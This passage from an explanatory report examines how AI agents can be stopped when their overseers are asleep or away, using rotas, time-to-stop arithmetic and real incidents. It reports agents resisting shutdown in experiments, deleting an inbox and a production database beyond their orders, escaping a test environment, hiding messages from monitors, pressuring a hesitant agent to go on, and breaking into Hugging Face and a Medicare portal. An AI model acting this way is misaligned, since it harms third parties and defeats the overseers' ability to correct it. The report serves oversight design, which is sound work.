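# Who can stop an AI system when the people in charge are absent

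## What it takes to stop an AI system, and the ways people can be absent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps. It runs code, edits files, sends messages or makes payments, with little human involvement between steps. A careful organisation names a person who is authorised to stop its agent if something goes wrong. But agents keep working through nights, weekends and holidays, when that person may be away.

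A mail-order company might use an agent to answer complaints and issue refunds around the clock. At 3 a.m. the agent starts refunding orders that nobody has complained about. A monitoring program detects the rise in payments and alerts the employee named in the company's emergency plan, but she is asleep and her phone is on silent. A warehouse supervisor on the night shift sees the refunds on a screen, but he has no login for the agent and doesn't know whether the company would want him to switch it off. The refunds continue until the employee wakes at seven.

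The scene is invented, but part of the appeal of agents is that they can do this kind of work overnight. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, told Fortune (2026) that an agent could usefully read 10,000 websites overnight, though he thought agents were best suited to work where mistakes do little harm. Many agents do not need a person to start them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Six were business platforms whose agents start work when triggered by an event, such as a new email or a change in a database, with no human involved while the task runs.

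### The agent and the people around it

A system counted as an agent in that index if it could work with minimal oversight, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change something in its surroundings and cope with vague instructions. How to stop an agent depends more on how it is built than on this definition. An agent consists of a model and a program that runs the model. When an agent emails a customer, the model only produces a request, and the program, which holds the password to the mail account, carries it out. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, emphasizes this division. The program is conventional software, so closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it, whatever the model produces.

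The developer trains the model and usually controls the servers on which it runs. The operator is the organisation or person that runs the agent and is responsible for it, which in our example is the mail-order company. A third firm often stands between them and sells the finished agent product. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the European Union's AI Act divides duties among the model provider (the developer), the system provider (the firm selling the agent product) and the deployer (the operator). Users give the agent tasks or deal with it as customers. The overseer is the person assigned to watch the agent and step in, and the responder is whoever is paged when an alert fires. At the mail-order company, the same employee has both roles and is asleep.

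This division of labour means no single party sees or controls everything. Staufer and colleagues point out that when a business builds an agent on another firm's platform, that firm cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the underlying model.

### Four things that "stopping" can mean

The mildest stop is to pause a task. The user can often do this with a button in the chat window, but the button may not end the work by itself. In Slack, a workplace messaging service, clicking the stop button sends a notice to the agent's program, and Slack's *agent_session_stopped event* documentation instructs developers to make the program end the work in response. If the developer has not subscribed to these notices, the user sees a loading indicator that does not respond to clicks. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others ran autonomously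 and had none, and two of the five browser agents gave users no easy way to intervene before a task finished.

Typing "stop" is weaker still, because the model decides whether to comply. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs in order to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Those set-ups were artificial, but the comparable rate in a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios was about 16 per cent, which is still far too high for an emergency control.

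Someone with access to the machine can stop an agent without the model's cooperation, either by telling the operating system to terminate the agent's program or by shutting the machine down. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, had to do this when her agent, OpenClaw, began deleting her inbox despite orders to ask before acting. It removed hundreds of emails, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Screenshots in Willison (2026) show her sending one message after another from her phone while the deletions continued. The deletions stopped when she reached the computer and, in her words in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, "killed all the processes on the host". In a company, system administrators or the cloud firm that hosts the program usually have this power. But someone,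 or an automatic scheduler, can start the program again elsewhere.

Revoking credentials takes away the passwords and digital keys a program uses to act, but leaves the program running. The operator's security staff can usually do this, as can the outside service that issued the key. If the mail-order company revoked the key to its payment account, the agent could still write to customers but could not send them money. Finding every key is difficult. Perez warns that a program that loses one tool may retry, substitute another or take a different route. An agent may also have started other agents, each with its own access. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) therefore proposes a legal framework that links agents' credentials in a chain, so that revoking one invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. Where a complete halt would itself cause heavy losses, the framework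 restricts what the agent may do rather than stopping it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a commercial product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

The broadest way to stop a model is to withdraw it from everyone, which normally only its developer can do. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. Withdrawing a model would be far too broad a response to one company's agent issuing refunds out of control. It would also be incomplete, because the agent's program keeps running after the model stops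 responding, and tool calls already under way can still go through.

None of the four reverses what the agent has already done, such as paying refunds or sending messages. Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also cause damage, for instance by leaving half the records in a database changed. An operator therefore has to work out in advance what counts as a safe state, meaning one in which the agent can leave the system without causing further harm.

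### Ability, authority and knowledge

Whichever kind of stop is needed, the person on the spot must have ability, stop authority and knowledge. Ability is access to the controls. Stop authority is the recognised right to use them without asking anyone else first. Knowledge is awareness that a stop is needed. Emergency plans tend to combine the three under a heading such as "responsible person", although different people often hold them.

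Yue had the authority to stop the agent, since the agent and the inbox were hers, and she could see the damage on her screen. But she lacked the ability, because she could only talk to the agent from her phone, not end its process. Many organisations may be in a similar position without knowing it. ISACA, a certification body for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 professionals for a survey released in March 2026. In that survey, 56 per cent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and only 12 per cent said that their organisation had a documented shutdown process and tested it regularly (ISACA, 2026).

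A worker at an oil refinery can see a danger and lack the authority to shut the unit down. US federal law assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators" and leaves other workers only the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them. After the 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, Perez recounts, California required refineries to give every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, and the operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. The warehouse supervisor at 3 a.m. is worse off than a Californian refinery worker, because nobody has even told him whom to advise.

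People who are at their posts and able to stop a system can still fail to recognize that they should. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert about suspicious agent activity and decided that the test in progress did not need to stop. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

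The authority to stop a system also needs protection against impostors. Perez reports a case in which a stranger took the display name of an agent's owner and gave the agent orders. Without checking anything else, the agent wiped its own files, handed over its administrator rights and switched itself off. A company that gives many people the authority to stop a system has to let the system check who is using that authority, or vandals could stop it from a chat window.

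Perez's study offers the largest count so far of which of the three is missing most often. It covers 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms and finds no stop at all in about 80 per cent of them. In 632 of those cases a stop was possible but absent. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of the 632, and technology in the other 126. For agentic systems, however, technology was missing in 30 cases out of 35. This is weak support for a rule that operators should build controls first and settle authority later, because only six of the 30 cases involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles and robots. "Authority" in the study also chiefly means a legal power to compel a stop, which is different from an employee's permission to press a button.

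Even all three together do not guarantee that someone will act. Early one morning in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. The stop button was marked, anyone was allowed to press it, and the danger was in plain view. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two incidents prove little about the campaign, but they suggest that even when everyone has the right to stop a machine, it may need to be a particular person's job to do so.

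### Six kinds of absence

"Nobody was there" covers several situations that call for different remedies.

| Kind of absence | What has gone wrong | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Off duty or asleep | The overseer could act, but the alert does not wake her or waits until morning | An escalation chain: an ordered list of people to whom an unanswered alert passes, with a time limit at each step |
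| Overloaded | The overseer is on duty but has more agents or alerts than one person can follow | Fewer alerts, and fewer false ones |
| Unreachable | The overseer is awake and fit, but no message gets through | Pre-delegation: someone else receives the authority in advance, for use only under stated conditions |
| Incapacitated | Illness, injury or exhaustion prevents the overseer from judging or acting | A lease, which is permission to run that ends unless someone renews it, or a dead-man device, which stops the machine when its operator ceases to give a sign of presence |
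| Post vacant | The named person has left, or the organisation never named anyone | Stop authority attached to a role, with a deputy |
| Present but slower than the system | The overseer sees the problem, but the agent finishes first | A comparison of the time a stop takes with the time the harm takes, and an automatic stop where the person would lose |

A monitoring program cannot distinguish most of these absences, because its page goes unanswered whether the responder is asleep, on a flight, unconscious or no longer with the company. The operator therefore has to choose a default on silence, which is what the system does when an alert or request gets no reply for an unknown reason. Incapacity can be harder to detect than the others, since a feverish or exhausted responder may still tap "acknowledge" and go back to sleep, which stops the escalation while the problem continues.

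Vacancy is the only kind of absence that an organisation can discover on an ordinary day by asking who holds the post. A fifth of the respondents in ISACA's poll did not know who was accountable for their AI applications, according to OODA Loop's *Most Cybersecurity Staff Don't Know How Fast They Could Stop a Cyber-Attack*. Some of those organisations may well have had someone in charge, but night staff who don't know who that is are not much better off than if the post were empty.

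Overload is harder to see, because the overseer is at her desk and the rota looks full. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If she reviews each action, she makes every decision herself and the agent saves her no work. If she checks only the overall pattern, she misses the single reply that reveals something told in confidence. Her attention also drifts, and anomalies start to look familiar. The paper proposes that she do much of her work before the agent starts, by setting its limits and the conditions under which it must call her. That gives her less to watch, but she still has to be free when it calls.

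A rota doesn't help when an agent acts faster than its overseer can. Perez gives the example of a trading agent that liquidates a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. Even a responder who was at the keyboard and authorized to act would barely have had time to read the alert.

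## Whether a person can step in before the harm is done

A person can prevent permanent damage only if the time to stop is shorter than the time to harm. The time to stop runs from the agent's first harmful action until the agent has stopped acting. The time to harm runs from that same action until there is damage that nobody can undo. If the time to stop is longer, a responder will be too late even with full authority, working controls and a phone alert they can hear.

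An operator has to make this comparison for each kind of harm, because one agent can do both slow and fast damage. When the mail-order company's agent pays unwarranted refunds, a person might well catch them in time, since each one costs little and the company can ask for the money back. If the same agent can also email every customer, it could send out other people's addresses, and no one could step in before the message was beyond recall seconds later.

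### The stages of a stop

The time needed to stop an agent is the sum of six intervals. This table uses invented figures for an agent that goes wrong at night while its responder is asleep at home.

| Stage | What has to happen | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A monitoring program notices that something is wrong | 2 |
| Notification | The alert reaches the responder's phone | 1 |
| Acknowledgement | She wakes and confirms that she is dealing with it | 5 |
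| Understanding | She finds out what the agent is doing and whether it is harmful | 15 |
| Decision | She, or a manager she calls, decides to stop it | 5 |
| Execution | She ends the program or revokes its credentials, and actions already under way finish | 2 |

The total is 30 minutes. An agent that takes 30 actions a minute takes 900 more actions in that time, and twenty agents with the same fault take 18,000. That total is plausible, although the pace is fast. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company counted "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune (2026). Hundreds of agents took part over about three days, so each acted on Hugging Face's systems far less often than the example assumes.

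The responder spends half of the 30 minutes understanding the problem. A better paging service could save one minute at most, and a more sensitive monitor could save nearly two but would cause more false alarms. Letting the responder halt the agent before investigating would cut the total to ten minutes, because she would no longer need to understand the problem and decide what to do first. This only makes sense where a halt leaves the agent's work in a safe state, since she will sometimes halt an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

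Operators should plan for a slow response rather than an average one. If the responder sleeps through the alert and acknowledges it after 35 minutes instead of five, the total time doubles from 30 minutes to an hour. To get real figures, operators need to hold unannounced drills at night, but ISACA's poll suggests that few organisations hold any.

### When the harm takes seconds

The number of actions is a poor guide to the damage, because a single action can be enough. The agent that deleted PocketOS's production database in nine seconds did so with one API call, a command that one program sends to another. The monitor in the table would have sent its alert almost two minutes after the database was gone. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

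PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a cloud company, which published its own report of what happened. According to Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume. Nobody had told it to delete anything. The token gave access to the whole account, far more than the work needed. Railway's API carried out the deletion at once, with no way to undo it. If a person had requested the same deletion through Railway's web dashboard, there would have been 48 hours to reverse it.

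So the time to harm for the same deletion was seconds by one route and two days by the other. Railway later recovered the data and changed the API so that every deletion now waits 48 hours. The delay gives a responder who needs half an hour, or even a night's sleep, enough time to stop a deletion, although it doesn't help anyone respond faster. But 48 hours can be too short over a weekend. If an agent deletes a database at six on Friday evening, the 48 hours run out at six on Sunday evening, 15 hours before staff come back at nine on Monday morning.

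Operators can also delay other actions so that a person has time to step in. Outgoing emails can wait in a queue for ten minutes, and large payments can wait until morning. Delays reduce the speed that the operator bought the agent for, and for some work, such as trading on a moving market, a delay would remove the reason for using an agent. In those cases, the operator needs an automatic stop or has to keep the agent from having the power to do that kind of harm.

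Having more time before the harm is done also doesn't help if nobody is watching. In July 2026 the investor Matt Shumer said that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had given the agent fewer safety restrictions than normal and that it worked alone for more than an hour before he stopped it. Stopping the agent after 30 minutes might have saved many of the files, depending on when the deletions began, but he got no alert that he needed to check on it.

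### How often nobody is watching

This matters less if agents rarely run unattended. The best evidence on that is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls, the single actions that its customers' agents took through its public API, and interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. It used its own model, Claude, to classify the data.

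Much of what Anthropic found is reassuring. A human appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of the tool calls, and 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, and the typical example was an email to a customer. In Claude Code the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Experienced users let the agent run without approving each step more often than beginners did, but they also interrupted it more, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent. They seem to have moved from approving each step to supervising the agent as it works.

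The same study also gives cause for worry, because no human was involved in 27 per cent of the calls, and the true share is probably higher. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that a call had no human involved, but it sometimes labelled a call as involving a human when none was. Human involvement also fell as tasks grew more complex, from 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

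The 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code also rose, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, before declining somewhat. About one turn in a thousand was therefore long enough for the whole 30-minute example to happen before the agent finished. Newer users approved everything automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users who had completed 750 sessions. Anthropic staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December.

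The low share of irreversible actions is less reassuring when an agent acts quickly. If 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, an agent that takes 900 actions will take about seven irreversible ones, and twenty such agents will take about 144. These figures are only a rough guide, because the 0.8 per cent is an average over mostly ordinary work. A malfunctioning agent is not doing ordinary work, and it could do no permanent harm or do all of it with its first action.

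The study's turn lengths come from interactive sessions, which a person starts and can follow, so they are weak evidence about agents that a timer or an incoming email sets off at night. The data also end in early 2026, when, Anthropic argued, users were giving agents less freedom than the models could handle. It cited an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. If users start giving agents as much freedom as the models can handle, unattended runs will get longer.

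More recent evidence is thinner, but it points that way. Nolan reports that in July 2026 technology companies were selling agents as able to ship code overnight and clear a backlog of files while staff slept. The software engineer Addy Osmani places most software development at a stage where the developer hands over a bounded task and stays nearby, able to interrupt but mostly uninvolved. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, he writes that checking moves to tests and other evidence the agent produces, partly because the developer may need to sleep.

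Agents also run in numbers too large for a person to watch each one. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, studied the agents that OpenAI was testing when the Hugging Face break-in happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages without permission in one week in July, and 700 joined the attack. More than 50 had posted within a few hours of the first message. An overseer who noticed and stopped one of them would have changed very little.

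An agent can also stop itself and ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. If nobody answers at night, the agent waits, which is harmless for most work. But it has to recognise that it should ask, and other agents may pressure it to continue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. In the table's example, that deadline would pass before the responder answered the phone.

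The evidence suggests that most agent actions still involve a person somewhere in the process. Unattended work is concentrated in long, complex jobs, where a fault has the most time to spread.

### The objection that the tests are contrived

Some of the best-known evidence on what unwatched agents do comes from staged tests. In its earlier work on "agentic misalignment", Anthropic found that leading models took harmful actions in invented scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Designers of such tests can arrange for everyone who might correct the model to be away or uninformed when it has to act. Critics call this contrived, because real offices are rarely empty at the critical moment and a model may guess that it is being tested and act as the story suggests. The results are also dated, as Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail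 tests.

The objection is fair if someone uses such a test to estimate how often agents will do harm. But a test with an absent overseer measures only how a model behaves once nobody can correct it. Estimating how often nobody can correct it requires usage data and real incidents. PocketOS and Shumer were both using agents for their own purposes, and no tester had arranged for them not to be watching.

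Some evidence also counts against the idea that models misbehave only because they realize they are being tested. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic then edited the transcript of one such incident to make it clearer to the model that it was not in a simulation. It found that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm.

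These incidents show that agents have done real damage while nobody was in a position to intervene, but nobody yet has a good estimate of how often this happens. In some of the incidents the models tried to stop the task, and Anthropic considers the damaging behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI's agents were running without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products.

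### Three alerts at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident is the best-documented case of people trying to stop agents that had got out of control. While OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a set of exercises called ExploitGym, the agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed chronology in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Greenblatt makes clear that the investigation by METR and Redwood Research did not cover how well OpenAI responded, so what follows relies on the company's own account.

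In late May 2026 an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June the on-call staff received an alert and traced it to an ExploitGym run. They established that the agents had turned a shared software store into a message board and were using it to move through the research network, but judged that the alert was no reason to stop the test. The failure was in that decision, since detection, notification and acknowledgement had all worked.

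The run continued for another week. Late on 4 July the agents' heavy activity took the software store offline, and on 5 July OpenAI's monitoring raised a second alert. This time responders found that someone or something had taken over the store with administrator rights. They opened a security incident at 19:50, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version online by 01:16 the next morning.

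This response was quick, but the leaders in charge of it did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were talking to one another. Colleagues had already seen signs of this communication in May and on 27 June. The leaders' staff closed the security holes they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents were on the public internet again.

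The break-in at Hugging Face then lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents first extracted secrets from one of its servers at 04:38 on 11 July and first ran commands on a server at 16:07, eleven and a half hours later. They took up to another 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Those intervals were many times longer than a 30-minute stop, so people had time to catch the agents, but no alert reached anyone at OpenAI.

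OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach only a week after it happened, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The third alert came on 19 July and concerned OpenAI's own systems, where agents were again at work. The table gives OpenAI's chronology of the rest of that day.

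| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual account activity | – |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the server underneath their environment | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
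| 17:34 | An agent solves the exercise that OpenAI had set | 5 h 31 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs | 5 h 34 min |

The agents kept gaining access for over four and a half hours after the alert, and the responders took about eleven times as long to begin a stop as the example allows for completing one. OpenAI's chronology does not show how much of that time they spent acknowledging the alert, understanding it and deciding what to do. The delay since the first theft of secrets from Hugging Face was about eight and a half days.

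Execution was also slow. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created, and disabled 311 storage areas the models had used for messages. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs the same day. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but they later found another version, which they shut down on 29 July. Two minutes for execution is realistic only if the operator can find every running agent. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt all test runs of a given type at once.

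All three alerts fell on a weekend: 27 June was a Saturday, and 5 and 19 July were Sundays. The break-in at Hugging Face also began on a Saturday. OpenAI does not attribute the delays to thin weekend staffing anywhere in its report. If alerts were equally likely on every day of the week, all three would fall on a weekend about one time in 43, which is unusual but does not prove that staffing was the cause. On 27 June, the on-call staff were there and investigated, but they made the wrong decision, which a fuller office might also have done.

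OpenAI puts more weight on detection. It has since expanded a system that monitors the models' written reasoning, which it says would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been ample time to stop the run, but an earlier page helps only if the people who receive it do so, and on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, they let the run continue. OpenAI appears to have reached the same conclusion, since it now expects responders to pause any activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes.

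### When nobody knows there is anything to stop

On 18 July, the day before the last of those alerts, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told the model to think up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on a police site that lists unsolved killings, and Claude filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

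Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms on real websites among four kinds of behaviour the company had found, and describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal. In Philadelphia, the impact was minimal because the spam filter caught the tip. The harmful action was a single click, which left no continuing attack for a responder to stop. If the tip had reached a detective, someone could still have withdrawn it by telephone before anyone acted on it. That might have left hours or days to prevent harm, but a warning that takes 81 days would have come too late.

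An OpenAI agent did something more serious in Australia, and the victim took about as long to find out. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

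The breach happened between about four and five in the morning on Friday 19 June, Australian Eastern Standard Time. That was late Thursday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, so the hour was probably not the problem at OpenAI's end. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". People could not watch that many runs as they happen, so anything the automatic monitors miss will go unnoticed until a similar review.

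Another four weeks passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. At 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. It was mid-morning in California, but nobody in Canberra was reading the inbox. The agency's staff found the email during a daily check at 2.12 p.m. on Friday, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began validating the report on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

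Services Australia opened OpenAI's email 84 days after the breach, but the email had sat unopened for less than two of those days. OpenAI took 54 days to find and document the breach and another 29 to report it. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records or of continued access to the system, so the delay may have done little harm in this case. But an agent that had kept its access could have used it for twelve weeks.

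Naming a responder, or paying her to stay awake, would not have shortened either delay, because no detection would have prompted her to act. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it needs safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Anthropic has built one for its own tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspect, which looks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks a suspect action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a human. This reduces the time to stop to almost nothing, and the person can work out what happened afterwards, even if she doesn't read the alert until Monday.

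A stop of this kind catches only what its designers thought to look for. This one would probably have missed the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because Claude had not escaped from anything. Anthropic had deliberately sent it to live web pages, and this page had a form to fill in.

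## Naming who may stop the system and who may restart it

A timely alert doesn't help if the person who reads it is unsure whether she has the authority to act. An operator can settle this in advance with a written list that is short enough to read quickly in an emergency. For each kind of stop, the list needs to name the role responsible for acting, a successor, the condition under which authority passes to the successor, and a rule for handing it back.

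### Writing the list

Each entry should name a role, such as the on-call engineer, rather than a person, because people change jobs and a list of names can be out of date for months before anyone notices. A rota should show who currently fills each role.

Someone who is normally awake while the holder is asleep is a better successor than the holder's closest colleague, even if she is more junior. The closest colleague is often the obvious choice, but travels to the same conferences and sleeps during the same hours. The successor needs her own login to the controls and should have used it at least once in a drill.

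The successor must be able to check for herself whether the condition for taking over has been met. If the condition is "the manager is unavailable", she has to guess about someone she can't reach, but she can check on a screen whether there has been "no acknowledgement five minutes after the page".

Handing authority back is easy to overlook. When the first holder wakes and logs in, two people may each believe they are in charge, and one may restart a system the other has just stopped. The successor should keep the authority until the first holder has read the log and both have confirmed the handover in writing. Similarly, a US president who has handed over power must declare in writing that he is fit to resume it.

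Suppose the mail-order company now runs twenty agents overnight. Twelve answer complaints and pay refunds, five reorder stock, and three screen card payments for fraud. Its list might look like this.

| Kind of stop | Whose job it is at night | Successor | The job passes when | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one task | Warehouse supervisor | Any employee on shift | The supervisor is off the floor | Warehouse supervisor |
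| End one agent's program | On-call engineer | Warehouse supervisor | No acknowledgement after 5 minutes | On-call engineer, once she knows the cause |
| Revoke the payment keys | On-call engineer | Second engineer, in another city | No acknowledgement after 5 minutes | An engineer and the finance manager together |
| Stop all 17 complaint and stock agents | On-call engineer | Warehouse supervisor | No acknowledgement after 5 minutes | Head of operations, or her deputy |
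| Move the three fraud agents to fixed rules | On-call engineer | Payments duty manager | No acknowledgement after 5 minutes | Payments duty manager and an engineer together |

The same rule for handing back control applies to every row. Only the developer can withdraw the model from all users, so the list leaves that action out, but it should include the developer's emergency phone number.

The table shows who is responsible for each stop, which is narrower than who is allowed to make it. The warehouse supervisor may end an agent's program at any time if he sees refunds pouring out, but after five minutes without an answer, he must. Separating duty from permission guards against what happened on the escalator at Davis station, where everyone was allowed to press the button but nobody was responsible for pressing it.

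### Why more people should be able to stop than restart

A needless stop usually costs less than a missed one. Let *p* be the probability that something is wrong, *S* the cost of a needless stop and *M* the cost of letting a fault run. Stopping has the lower expected cost when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *S*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *S* / (*S* + *M*). If a needless stop costs the company $400 in late replies and a night of false refunds costs $20,000, the threshold is about 2 per cent, so the supervisor should stop the agent even if he is fairly sure it is working properly.

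This is why stopping should be easy, and a second calculation shows why many people should be able to do it. Suppose each of five employees has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a fault and stopping the agent. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them stops it is 99 per cent. But if each of them also stops a healthy agent on one night in a hundred, the company will have a needless stop about one night in twenty, which it can afford at $400 a stop.

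The same arithmetic is a reason to limit who can restart the system. If each of the five has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly believing that a faulty agent is fixed, and any one of them can restart it, the chance of a bad restart is 41 per cent. If two particular people must agree, the chance falls to 1 per cent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the general problem "the unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for all of them. With a right to stop, the most worried member decides, which is tolerable as long as stopping the system does little harm.

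Real people are less independent than this. Colleagues on one shift watch the same screens and follow each other's lead, so five of them may be little better than two.

### Stop-work authority, the Toyota cord and the reactor operator

Several industries adopted this asymmetry long before AI agents existed. Since 2013, US federal rules have allowed anyone on board an offshore oil or gas platform to stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal, and whoever receives the instruction must comply immediately. Only the person with "ultimate work authority" may decide that the danger has passed, and that person must record the decision in writing. Everyone must know at all times who holds that authority, including when it passes to someone else.

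Toyota's line-stop cord gives assembly workers a more limited power to stop the line. A worker who sees a defect pulls the cord, which lights a signal and summons the team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point. If the leader has solved the problem by then, a second pull cancels the stop. Otherwise, that section of the line halts. Because the line stops unless the leader decides it can safely continue, the worker doesn't have to persuade anyone to stop it.

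Under ANSI N18.7, the national standard for procedures at American nuclear plants, the operator at the controls has both the right and the duty to shut down the reactor if he judges its safety to be in jeopardy, or if it should have shut down automatically and has not. After an automatic shutdown, staff must find the cause and determine that the plant can run safely before they restart it.

A failure at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey in February 1983 shows why the check before restarting matters. On 22 February the control system signalled for an automatic shutdown, and an operator shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment. The automatic breakers had failed, but nobody noticed, and the plant started up again. Three days later the breakers failed again, and about 30 seconds passed before an operator shut the reactor down by hand. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)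 then told all plants to review every unplanned shutdown systematically before restarting.

OpenAI's restart on 7 July 2026 went wrong in a similar way. The day before, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt software store had failed, so the repair seemed to work. Within a day of the restart, agents were on the internet again, and they soon had a new message board. The old board had consisted of text files, but this time, according to OpenAI, agents wrote their messages into folder names. Those agents had gone through training while the old board was open. The system would have passed a restart check that covered only the known holes.

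OpenAI was stricter after the break-in at Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused all work in research clusters where its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume, and moved safety and alignment research to the new, more secure environments first. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting. OpenAI chose this narrow restart and still writes of "great cost and delays".

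### When stopping is itself dangerous

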